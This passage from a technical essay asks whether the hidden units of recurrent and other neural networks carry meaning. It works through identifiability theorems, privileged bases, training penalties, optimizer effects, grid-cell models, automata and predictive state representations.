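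For two units, this can be done by hand using the power series of tanh. The series contains only odd powers, and the coefficient of uᵏ in the first response is a known constant times the sum of c bᵏ over the units. For k = 1, 3, 5 and 7, these sums are 2.5, 8.5, 32.5 and 128.5. Each sum from the third on is five times the previous sum minus four times the sum before that (32.5 = 5 × 8.5 − 4 × 2.5, and 128.5 = 5 × 32.5 − 4 × 8.5). The squares of the input weights are therefore the solutions of z² = 5z − 4, which are 4 and 1, so the input weights are 2 and 1 up to sign. The readout weights, 1 and 0.5, then follow from the first two sums. The sum-and-difference version has the same first sum, 2.5, but its second is 20.5.

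This step fails if s is linear. With s(x) = x, the first response is 2u + 0.5u = 2.5u, which gives only the sum of c b. The units can't be separated because rescaled copies of a straight line are multiples of each other. Polynomials cause a similar problem. The function s(x) = x + x³ is curved, but the first response then gives only two sums, 2.5 and 8.5, which can't determine four weights.

We can find D by giving the network an input u and then, at the second step, a very large input. The old state influences the new one through A, inside s, and through D, outside it. The large input pushes every unit onto the flat part of s, where small changes in the old state no longer affect its value, so only the influence through D remains. The sensitivity of the second output to the first input approaches the sum of c d b s′(bu) over the units, where s′ is the slope of s and d is the unit's entry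 in D. The rescaled copies of s′ are also linearly independent, and b and c are already known, so this sum determines each d.

Finding A takes a tiny first input, possibly some steps with no input, and then an input u at the last step. While the state is close to zero, the network behaves like a linear model with update matrix D + A (after rescaling so that s has slope 1 at zero). The last input separates the units because it puts them on different parts of the curve, where each passes on a different fraction of the signal. In the two-unit model, the sensitivity of the second output to the first input is

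1.8 s′(2u) + 0.25 s′(u)

In the sum-and-difference version it is 1.725 s′(3u) + 0.325 s′(u). Both expressions equal 2.05 when u is zero, and we can observe only this total in the linear models. When u is nonzero, we can tell the two terms apart. Dividing out the readout weights of the first version gives AB = (1.8, 0.5), and one more silent step gives A²B = (1.62, 0.25). We now know what A does to (2, 1) and (1.8, 0.5), which span the plane, so we know A completely. Controllability guarantees that this method also works with more units.

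Albertini and Sontag show that, in principle, a single input signal can distinguish every pair of continuous-time networks that behave differently, provided the activation function is analytic and its slope is bounded. They add that a random signal should work, at least in theory. They give no algorithm, and they list noise and the amount of data needed as open problems, both of which matter a great deal in practice. At an input of 0.1, for example, the seventh-power term used above contributes about 0.0000007 to an output of about 0.25. Larger inputs make the units easier to distinguish, but the theorem doesn't bound how much the weights of two networks can differ when their outputs agree only approximately.

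### Continuous time, biases and other starting states

The same conclusion holds in continuous time, where the state changes at a rate of −x + s(Ax + Bu), but the requirements on s are weaker. An odd analytic function only has to be nonlinear and have a nonzero slope at zero, so s(x) = x + x³ qualifies.

If the activation function s isn't odd, flipping a unit's sign changes the network's behaviour, and only reordering the units preserves it. A two-unit network then has 2 equivalent versions instead of 8. The theorem still requires s and its second derivative to be zero at zero, which excludes the logistic function because it equals 0.5 there. The activation function need not be known exactly. If two activation functions have a slope of 1 at zero and share the value of one suitable higher derivative there, two typical networks that use them can behave identically only if the functions are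 the same or one is the other rotated by half a turn about the origin.

Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, drop the assumption that the network starts at zero, for networks with D = 0. A nonzero starting state x₀ adds Ax₀ inside s, so they need shifted as well as rescaled copies of s to be linearly independent. With this property, behaviour determines the starting state along with the weights, up to the same signed permutation. (Starting at rest is still a common assumption, and *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics*, a 2024 paper on networks with cycles, makes it too.)

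This version replaces the conditions on controllability and readout weights with observability, which can mostly be checked by tracing connections between units. The trace starts with the units that have a readout weight, adds the units that feed into them, and repeats. The network is observable if the trace reaches every unit and no direction in the state space is mapped to zero by both A and C. Some models that are not minimal when linear therefore become minimal with tanh. If both decay rates in the linear two-unit model were 0.9, one unit could replace both. With tanh, both units are needed, because tanh(2u) + 0.5 tanh(u) is not a rescaled copy of tanh. The nonlinearity affects how many units a behaviour requires as well as which coordinates they use.

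These theorems also leave out the bias, the constant that most recurrent networks add inside the activation function. For a plain tanh network, the bias is easy to include. The first response becomes a sum of shifted and rescaled copies of tanh, and their independence determines B, C and the biases. If the first input is then held fixed while the second varies, the state x₁ left by the first input shifts each unit's curve by that unit's entry in Ax₁, so the second output determines Ax₁. The states that different first inputs can produce span the state space, so A is determined as well. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also lists a uniqueness result for tanh recurrent networks that Kimura published in 2002.

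### Feedforward networks and the choice of activation function

The first response of a recurrent network is the output of a feedforward network with one hidden layer, and uniqueness theorems for feedforward networks of this kind are slightly older than those for recurrent ones. Robert Hecht-Nielsen had asked whether the obvious symmetries of these networks are the only ones. In 1992, Sussmann answered this for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output, including biases. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates the result that two networks compute the same function exactly when one can be turned into the other by swapping hidden units and flipping their signs. This holds for minimal networks, whose function can't be computed with fewer hidden units.

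Fefferman and Markel extended this to tanh networks with many layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), but they needed stronger conditions. All weights and biases have to be nonzero, biases within a layer have to differ in size, and certain ratios of weights must not be simple fractions. Real networks often violate the first condition because they have missing connections. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020), Vlačić and Bölcskei settled the question for feedforward tanh networks in general. They trace all the remaining freedom to identities that the activation function satisfies, such as tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0.

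Some curved functions satisfy many more identities. Clipped ReLU, written ρ here, equals its input between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 below that range and at 1 above it. It satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ ρ(2t) + ½ ρ(2t − 1)

At t = 0.75, for example, the right side is 0.5 + 0.25. Two units can therefore replace one without changing the outputs, and the replacement can be repeated indefinitely. Ordinary ReLU lets each unit be rescaled by a positive number, and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that even ReLU networks with no removable neurons can have further freedom. So whether a nonlinearity fixes the units depends partly on which function it is.

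Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, prove that clipped ReLU can be approximated arbitrarily closely by activation functions for which behaviour determines the whole network, as long as no two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases. If we replaced clipped ReLU with one of these functions, the one-unit and two-unit versions would no longer be exactly equivalent, but their outputs could differ by too little to measure. A uniqueness theorem can therefore depend on differences too small to matter in practice. For tanh the differences can be large, as the outputs of 1.345 and 0.937 show, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that.

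The theorems also assume agreement on every possible input. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that agreement on a smaller set of inputs can only leave more freedom. The proof requires varying the input continuously, which is impossible for a language model because it receives one of a finite number of symbols at each step.

### Is the form of the network just notation?

We can store the sum and difference of the two tanh units instead of the units themselves. With z = Tx, the update becomes z_t = T tanh(A T⁻¹ z_(t−1) + B u_t), and the outputs stay the same. This doesn't violate the theorem, because T now multiplies the output of tanh, so the network no longer has the standard form. Someone who accepts only basis-independent facts could say that the standard form is a convention, so the units it picks out are conventional too.

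The units can still be found in the new coordinates. Every state after the first step is a sum of two fixed vectors, the columns of T, each multiplied by the output of one tanh. The theorem implies that, apart from order and sign, no other typical network in the standard form produces this behaviour. Having a unit with an input weight of 2 or −2 is therefore as much an invariant of the tanh network as the decay rate of 0.9 is of the linear model. The remaining disagreement is whether we should care about the standard form, given that other kinds of model could produce the same outputs.

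Albertini and Sontag discuss a case that is harder for the view that the nonlinearity fixes the units. The state x of a network changes at a rate of −x + s(Ax) + Gu, where G holds the input weights. If A is invertible, the change of coordinates z = Ax turns this into −z + A s(z) + AGu, which is also a common way to write a recurrent network. Within each form, behaviour fixes the coordinates up to order and sign, but each entry of z is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Two researchers using different forms could therefore record different values for "unit 1" of the same network, and both could correctly claim that behaviour fixes their coordinates. They would agree on the matrix A, which describes how the units connect, but a claim about a unit's value has to specify the form.

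### Privileged bases and nameable features

A network's behaviour can fully determine a unit that stands for nothing a person could name. In the tanh version of the sum-and-difference model, each unit also feeds into the other, so neither holds a separate memory. By the theorem, the model's behaviour still determines its units as firmly as in the tidier version, whose units are easier to describe.

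The idea of a privileged basis is a proposed explanation for why units might still be nameable. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and they assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden activity. Features in a linear layer can point in any direction, but an activation function that acts on each unit separately makes the directions of the units special, or privileged. For instance, if a feature has a unit to itself, ReLU can remove small, unwanted values of that feature without disturbing the others. If the feature is spread over several units, the same operation affects whatever else those units carry, so the activation function encourages features to line up with units.

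One test of this view used small feedforward networks that had to compress ten features into five hidden units and then reconstruct them. The weights of a single unit were hard to interpret when the hidden layer was linear, but many units responded to exactly one feature when it used ReLU.

The number of features each unit responded to depended on how often the features were active. When each feature was active at least about half the time, every unit responded to a single feature. When each was active only 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the network represented eight features with its five units, and every unit responded to more than one. The architecture was the same, so the privileged basis can't by itself explain the difference. These results come from the network with the lowest error out of the 1,000 that Elhage and colleagues trained for each setting, though they say that typical solutions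 were often similar.

The task also didn't require the hidden ReLU. When the hidden units had biases, training made the biases positive, which moved the units into the range where ReLU is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, a task that requires the nonlinearity, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six hidden units, each feature got one unit for its positive values and another for its negative values.

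## The view that training gives units their meaning

Elhage and colleagues' compression networks all had the same architecture, but the training data affected whether a hidden unit responded to one feature or to several. Training could matter even more in a linear model, because applying any invertible matrix to the hidden state and adjusting the weights to match gives an equivalent version with the same behaviour. Training stops at one of these versions, and the penalties, the constraints on activity and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) all influence which one. On this view, units have a meaning if these influences regularly lead to versions whose axes represent something definite.

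### Penalties on the weights

Among versions of a linear model with the same behaviour, a penalty on the sum of squared weights favours those with the smallest sum. Helmke (1993), in *Balanced Realizations for Linear-Systems*, proved a general theorem on when there are equivalent versions that minimise a given function unchanged by rotations, and how far those versions are unique. The sum of squared weights is one such function. For a minimal model, the versions with the smallest sum differ only by rotations.

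We can test whether a version has reached the minimum. If no small change of basis lowers the sum, the weights satisfy

A Aᵀ + B Bᵀ = Aᵀ A + Cᵀ C

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Roughly, the weights leading into the units balance the weights leading out of them. The two-unit model as first written fails this test because its input weights are twice its readout weights. Rescaling each unit until the two are equal lowers the sum from 7.31 to 6.06.

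| Version of the two-unit model | Input weights | Readout weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 7.31 | 5.90 |
| Separate memories, balanced | 1.41, 0.71 | 1.41, 0.71 | 6.06 | 5.64 |
| Sum and difference, balanced | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 6.06 | 5.80 |
| One unit for input and output | 1.58, 0 | 1.58, 0 | 6.06 | 4.88 |

The last three versions are rotations of one another, and the squared penalty is the same for all of them. The penalty rules out stretching and shearing but doesn't determine the axes. In a model with 100 units, it reduces the freedom from 10,000 dimensions to 4,950. The balanced form from control theory has the same limitation. Helmke obtains it by minimising a different function, the sum of how strongly inputs drive the state and how strongly the state affects the outputs. Rotations don't change that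 function either, so ranking the directions and using them as axes is a further convention.

Plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, doesn't favor particular axes in a linear model either. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance within each matrix, every rotated set of starting weights is as likely as the original, and training from a rotated set gives a rotated copy of the same final model. With very small steps, gradient descent also keeps the difference between the two sides of the balance condition at its starting value, so a model that starts with small weights ends up nearly balanced even without a penalty.

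A penalty on the absolute values of the weights does distinguish axes, because signed permutations are the only rotations that leave it unchanged for every set of weights. But it may not select the axes we would have picked. In the version with the smallest sum in the table, unit 1 receives all the input and supplies all the output, while unit 2 is connected only to unit 1 and itself. The penalty therefore favors this simple wiring, even though unit 1 mixes the slow and the fast memory and the units lose their separate roles.

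### Non-negative activity and an energy cost

Training can also penalize the units' activity. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), by James Whittington and colleagues, combines a penalty on squared activity with the requirement that no unit's activity is negative. Both constraints come from biology, since firing uses energy and neurons can't fire at negative rates. ReLU networks with an activity penalty also meet them. The paper argues, from theory and experiments, that non-negativity makes single neurons selective for single factors, the separate variables that make up the data.

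The original proof assumed that the factors are statistically independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for a linear network that has to store the factors s in its activity z and recover them perfectly:

z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, with every entry of z at least 0

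Among all networks that do this, they look for the one with the lowest average squared activity plus a multiple of the squared weights.

The constants in b_in determine the outcome. A unit that carries a factor ranging from −1 to 1 needs a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, and this constant adds to the energy used at every moment. We can compare two ways of storing two such factors in two units. The first gives each factor its own unit, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. The second stores (s₁ + s₂ + b)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂ + b)/√2, where b is the smallest constant that keeps both units non-negative. Apart from the constants, the second is a rotation of the first, so their squared weights are equal.

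| Combinations of the two factors in the data | Energy, one factor per unit | Energy, mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, with a correlation of 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, both factors sometimes reach their minimum together, so their sum falls to −2 and the mixed units need b = 2. In the last row, one factor is always zero when the other is at an extreme, so the sum never falls below −1, b = 1 is enough, and mixing saves energy. The correlation in the second row makes no difference because all four combinations of extreme values still occur. This is why the title contrasts range with independence.

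For two factors, the general condition can be drawn. We measure each factor from its mean and flip its sign if it reaches further below the mean than above it. F is then the matrix with the squared minimum of each factor on the diagonal and minus their covariance off the diagonal. The best network gives each unit at most one factor exactly when the curve yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 lies inside the smallest convex shape containing all the data. In the first and last rows of the table, the curve is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. In the second row, it is a tilted ellipse, which also fits inside the square.

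When the condition holds, the constraints leave almost no freedom to mix units, though we can still renumber them. Dorrell and colleagues showed that the boundary is sharp by building a dataset in which removing one data point turned single-factor units into mixed ones. In another test, a nonlinear network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where the pixel was within that region. Its hidden units separated these two variables only with the constraints, so the axes a person would find natural didn't come from ReLU or the task alone.

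The recurrent experiments followed the same pattern. Linear non-negative networks had to generate two cosine waves indefinitely. The best units mixed the waves when one frequency was a whole multiple of the other. For example, cos(2t) always equals 2cos²(t) − 1, so cos(t) and cos(2t) can't both be at their minimum at once, and a corner of their joint range is missing. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, each unit carried one wave. The same happened with ratios such as 3 to 2, although the proof for such ratios covers only limited settings. Results were similar for ReLU networks that received pulses at two frequencies and had to output waves at the sum and difference of those frequencies.

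Another test trained ReLU networks to reproduce the activity of randomly connected tanh networks. The ReLU units stayed specialised when the tanh units were made more correlated, as long as the corners of the tanh units' joint range remained. Removing the corners made the ReLU units mix. In a navigation task, linear recurrent networks were trained to output their own position and their displacement from a reward. Separate units represented position and reward even when many rooms had rewards in the same fixed places, and the units mixed only when every room had rewards in those places.

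These results describe the best network under the constraints, and training may not reach that network. The proofs also assume that the factors can be recovered perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues find that if the network can trade accuracy against energy, it ignores very rare data points, so a corner that almost never occurs is effectively missing. A unit can also look mixed simply because a researcher has overlooked a variable. In a simulation with three correlated objects, each unit encoded one object, but someone who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the units for the third as mixed.

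### Optimizers that treat each weight separately

Even without special penalties, the optimizer can make the path of training depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales each weight's step using running statistics of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), gradient descent steps along (3, 4), but Adam makes both steps the same size and moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along the gradient.

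The best-known evidence that this affects hidden activity comes from transformers, the architecture of most language models. Each layer of a transformer uses matrices to read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. An invertible change of basis can therefore leave the outputs unchanged, much as in a linear recurrent model. Yet Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of this vector take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to find out why, using a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had extreme values.

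Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of each vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured value was far higher, and rotating the activity at random brought it down to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails remained when the normalisation step was replaced with one that rotations don't affect, so that step was not the cause. Rotating the finished model's weights changed its loss far less than the loss varied between training runs, so rounding errors in stored numbers were an unlikely cause.

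The researchers also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and it performed as well as the original. The residual stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every reading and writing step had its own rotation, only small tails remained, so the layers seem to produce the large values together. The researchers suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the heavy tails because it was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes, but they said they hadn't proved it.

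Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps, so the two runs also differed greatly in length. They call the result conclusive. It is strong for this model, but it covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

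Rotations can also affect how well Adam works. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, report that transformers train worse when a random rotation mixes their parameters, though some structured rotations do no harm or even help. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's rotations, which did no harm, were structured, so the two findings don't conflict. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the data instead and found that even small rotations could make Adam settle on a straight decision boundary further from the best one than the one gradient descent found.

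None of these experiments measured the hidden state of a recurrent network. They do show that one training method can respect an architecture's symmetry while another does not, even though neither changes the architecture. However, Adam can make a unit's values unusually large without giving the unit a role that a person would recognise.

### Moving the axes of the activation function

If the stored coordinates were special in themselves, activity should line up with them whatever the activation function. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by building versions of tanh that act along directions other than those of the units, sometimes along more directions than there are units. He used them in small feedforward autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. To limit other influences, he trained the networks by gradient descent with momentum, without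 penalties or normalisation.

The method counts how many activity vectors fall inside a narrow cone as the cone turns through a plane spanned by two of the activation function's axes. In the setting he used most, the cone includes vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre. If activity gathers around the axes, the count rises each time the cone passes one. In a network with 24 units and 48 activation axes, this rise and fall appeared only after training, in step with the axes. In a smaller network, he repeated the count using random directions and then the stored units, and found no comparable oscillation with either.

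The measured layer had no activation function directly before it, so the squashing effect of tanh couldn't by itself have aligned the layer's activity with the axes that the next step used. Training had changed the earlier weights to suit those axes. This complicates the division between architecture and training, because the architecture supplied the axes but the activity lined up with them only after training.

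Bird also describes a few directions that seem to respond to sky and water, to vehicles, or to eyes. He chose these by hand and calls the interpretations subjective. The "eyes" direction also responds to cars, perhaps because headlights look like eyes. The alignment is better supported than these labels. The experiments didn't include recurrent networks, where the same axes would affect the state again at every step.

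### Grid cells in recurrent networks

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when the animal is at certain places, which together form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Researchers have long linked them to path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. A recurrent network can learn this task, and if its units come to respond like grid cells, training has apparently given single units a recognisable pattern of activity.

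The first results were mixed. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks on path integration and found units with grid patterns, though the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a larger model, but these may be no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the mathematics of pattern formation, which they developed further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They trained networks to output the activity of simulated place cells, which respond to particular locations. Their argument has two stages. First, the outputs determine which spatial waves are most useful to the hidden units. If each place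 cell has a centre-surround response, with excitation in the middle and inhibition around it, the best waves share one wavelength but can run in any direction. These waves span a subspace, and because the readout is linear, any basis of this subspace works equally well. At this stage, a single unit could have a striped, square or hexagonal pattern.

The second stage requires firing rates to be non-negative. The energy argument from the two-factor example roughly explains why this favours hexagons. If each pattern has a variance of 1, stripes made of one wave need a constant of 1.41 added to stay non-negative, and a square lattice made of two perpendicular waves needs 2. A hexagonal lattice made of three waves at 60 degrees needs only 1.22, if their peaks coincide. Sorscher and colleagues derive the preference differently but also conclude that non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs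 are both essential.

The brain's grid cells also form modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice, shifted in position from cell to cell, and each module has a different lattice. The theory in *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) predicts that the best code contains frequencies that aren't whole multiples of one another. Dorrell and colleagues' range condition implies that separate units should carry these frequencies, which would explain why individual cells don't mix the lattices of different modules.

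Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, object that path integration doesn't produce the pattern. Their recurrent networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose and tuned the target outputs to produce them. They add that the resulting units lack key properties of biological grid cells and that the target outputs may not be biologically plausible. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) again argue that researchers insert the grids through mechanisms unrelated to path integration.

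Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, reply that their theory predicts these failures. Hexagonal cells appear reliably when the theory's conditions are met, and not otherwise. This is a good answer to the charge that the result is fragile, but it doesn't explain why a brain should meet those conditions. A referee, in a comment published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, makes the related complaint that such modelling mixes up two aims: testing what grid cells are for, and taking their function as known in order to look for the biological conditions that produce them.

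The two sides disagree less about the meaning of hidden units than they seem to. Both accept that networks can solve path integration without grid units, so the task doesn't determine the patterns of single units. The two design choices also have different effects. Changing the target outputs changes the behaviour that the network has to learn, and therefore the subspace of useful waves. The behaviour doesn't determine the axes within that subspace, but non-negativity restricts them.

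Hexagons can also arise without non-negativity. In the model of *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020), 73 per cent of units had significant hexagonal patterns, and these remained without a non-negativity constraint. The model did need isotropic scaling, which means that a step of a given length changes the hidden state by the same amount whatever the step's direction. This condition concerns distances, which rotations preserve, so it can't choose axes by itself. It may instead shape the subspace. If a module contains only three waves at 60 degrees to one another, every weighted sum of them repeats on the same hexagonal lattice, so the repetition would appear in every basis.

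Optimisation details also matter. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that four-sided patterns replaced hexagonal ones when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) passed a threshold and the limit on gradient size was loose. An explanation of how training made a unit a hexagonal grid cell may therefore have to include the learning rate.

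## The view that a state means what it predicts

Although a grid unit's pattern may depend on the learning rate, a trained network's later outputs depend only on its current hidden state and future inputs. The fourth view defines the state by the outputs it leads to for every possible sequence of future inputs. Hermann and Krener's second reduction step relies on the same definition.

### States of a finite automaton

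The definition is easiest to apply to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol can change its state, and its final state determines whether it accepts or rejects the string. Suppose it should accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. The histories 1 and 0100 belong to the same state because, whatever symbols follow, the automaton should accept both of the resulting strings or neither. The histories 1 and 11 belong to different states because it should accept 1 and reject 11. Every history belongs to one of two states, odd or even.

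John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a finite automaton can recognise a set of strings exactly when the histories fall into finitely many such classes. The smallest automaton has one state per class, and any two smallest automata for the same set differ only in the names of their states.

If two histories take an automaton to the same state, the automaton accepts the same continuations of both, so the histories belong to the same class. Every automaton for the set therefore needs at least one state per class, and a smallest automaton has exactly one. The classes also determine its transitions, because two histories that share a class still share one after the same symbol is added to both.

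This uniqueness is very strong, but it applies to states, not units. If the theorem determines four automaton states, a network could still store them in four units, with one switched on at a time, or in two units that hold a binary number.

### Weighted automata and linear networks

A weighted automaton keeps a list of numbers instead of an ordinary automaton's single current state, and it outputs a number. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, define it as a starting vector, one matrix for each symbol, and readout weights. To process a string, it multiplies the starting vector by each symbol's matrix in turn and then applies the readout weights.

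The odd-or-even automaton can take this form with two numbers, one for odd and one for even. The starting vector is (0, 1). The matrix for 0 changes nothing, the matrix for 1 swaps the two numbers, and the output is the first number. If we apply the sum-and-difference matrix from the two-unit model, the first unit always holds 1. The second starts at −1 and changes sign each time the input is 1, and the output is half their sum. Both versions recognise the same strings, but the transformed version has no "odd" or "even" unit.

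Li and colleagues note that we can use any invertible matrix to rewrite a weighted automaton without changing its function. Conversely, if two minimal weighted automata have the same function, exactly one invertible matrix turns the first into the second, by an argument like the one for Kalman's theorem. We can therefore mix the units of a weighted automaton freely, not just rename them like the states of an ordinary automaton.

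Both results can be read from a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, where each entry is the output for the history followed by the continuation. This is the Hankel matrix again, with strings in place of time steps. For a set of strings, the number of different rows is the number of states in the smallest ordinary automaton, and the rank of the table is the number of units in the smallest weighted automaton. The rank can be infinite. Li and colleagues give the example of strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, which no weighted automaton can recognise.

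Some recurrent networks are weighted automata. A second-order recurrent network multiplies each unit's previous value by each entry of the input, and its new values are weighted sums of these products. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) reports that such networks are equivalent to weighted automata if they have no activation function and the inputs are discrete symbols. Li and colleagues prove this equivalence without changing the number of units. Each symbol enters as a vector with a single 1, which selects one update matrix. Foerster and colleagues' bracket-counting network also selects a matrix for each symbol. It then adds a constant, but one extra unit fixed at 1 can supply that constant, so this network is also a weighted automaton.

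### Coordinates that are predictions

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a basis in which every coordinate is a prediction. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and its value as the probability that the observations occur if someone takes the actions. A predictive state representation stores the values of a few tests from which the values of all other tests follow. Each coordinate has a meaning by definition, and anyone who could return to the same history many times could check its value by running the test.

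The idea came from Herbert Jaeger, whose observable operator models (2000) describe a process with one matrix for each possible observation. Littman and colleagues extended it to systems that respond to actions. The output-and-next-output version of the two-unit model is a simple case of the idea, without probabilities.

A probabilistic example is a source that is either quiet or active. It always emits 0 when quiet, and emits 0 or 1 with equal probability when active. After each symbol, it stays in the same condition with probability 0.8. We never observe the condition directly, which makes this a hidden Markov model.

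At first, we consider both conditions equally likely. Only an active source can emit a 1, so after a 1 the source is active at the next step with probability 0.8. Suppose a 0 follows. The probability that the source was active and emitted a 0 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability that it was quiet and emitted a 0 is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The source was therefore active with probability 2/3, and it will be active at the next step with probability 0.6.

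| History | Quiet, active | Next symbol 0, next symbol 1 | Next symbol 1, next two symbols 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.543, 0.457 | 0.771, 0.229 | 0.229, 0.146 |

Each row describes one state in three sets of coordinates. The matrix [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] converts the beliefs into the first pair of predictions, and [[0, 0.5], [0.1, 0.2]] converts them into the second pair. Both matrices are invertible, so choosing the tests means choosing a basis. When a 1 arrives, the first coordinate falls from 0.75 to 0.6 in the first pair but rises from 0.25 to 0.4 in the second.

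Not every pair of tests gives a basis. The probability of 11 is always 0.4 times the probability of 1, so adding the test 11 to the test 1 contributes nothing. (Because the two beliefs add up to 1, a single number would be enough if we also allowed added constants. A matrix plus a constant is an affine map.)

We can now update the predictions without referring to the hidden conditions. Write P(01) for the probability that the next two symbols are 0 and then 1. Suppose P(1) is 0.4, P(01) is 0.18, and a 0 arrives. The new P(1) is the old probability of 01 divided by the old probability of 0, or 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3. The new P(01) is the old probability of 001 divided by the old probability of 0. In this model, the probability of 001 always equals 1.2 P(01) − 0.3 P(1), which is 0.096 here, so the new P(01) is 0.096 / 0.6 = 0.16, as in the table. The weight −0.3 is negative, so the weights in these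 sums aren't probabilities, even though the coordinates are. Littman and colleagues also find a negative weight in their own example.

The main theorem in "Predictive Representations of State" is that any system with a finite hidden-state model also has a linear predictive representation, with no more tests than the smallest such model has states. The proof gives a procedure for finding the tests. For each candidate, we list its probability from every hidden state. If this list isn't a weighted sum of the lists for the tests we've already kept, we keep the candidate and then try longer tests made by adding one step to its beginning. The search ends when the list for every longer test is a weighted sum of the lists we've kept.

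In an example from Littman and colleagues, a system moves along a line of five positions. One action shifts it randomly to the left or right, and another resets it to the right end, where a further reset produces a 1. The procedure finds five tests. They point out that two would be enough with a nonlinear update, so even the number of coordinates depends on the operations we allow.

Predictions also give a meaning to units that nobody designed as tests. Suppose a unit in a model of the quiet-or-active source stores the belief in "quiet" minus the belief in "active". Its value always equals both P(0) − 3 P(1) and 10 P(01) − 6 P(1), and the predictive view gives no reason to prefer either description. In a predictive state representation, each coordinate has a simple meaning because a person chose the tests, but nobody has made that choice for a trained network.

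### Belief states in trained networks

Trained networks may still represent the states this view describes, in some coordinate system. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this with transformers trained to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by small hidden Markov models. For every input sequence, they calculated the ideal belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They then used linear regression to find the affine map that best predicted these beliefs from the network's activity.

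One of their sources has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The ideal beliefs form a fractal, and with the regression they found a closely matching pattern in a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activity. The fit improved during training, and it was still close when they fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone didn't produce the fractal.

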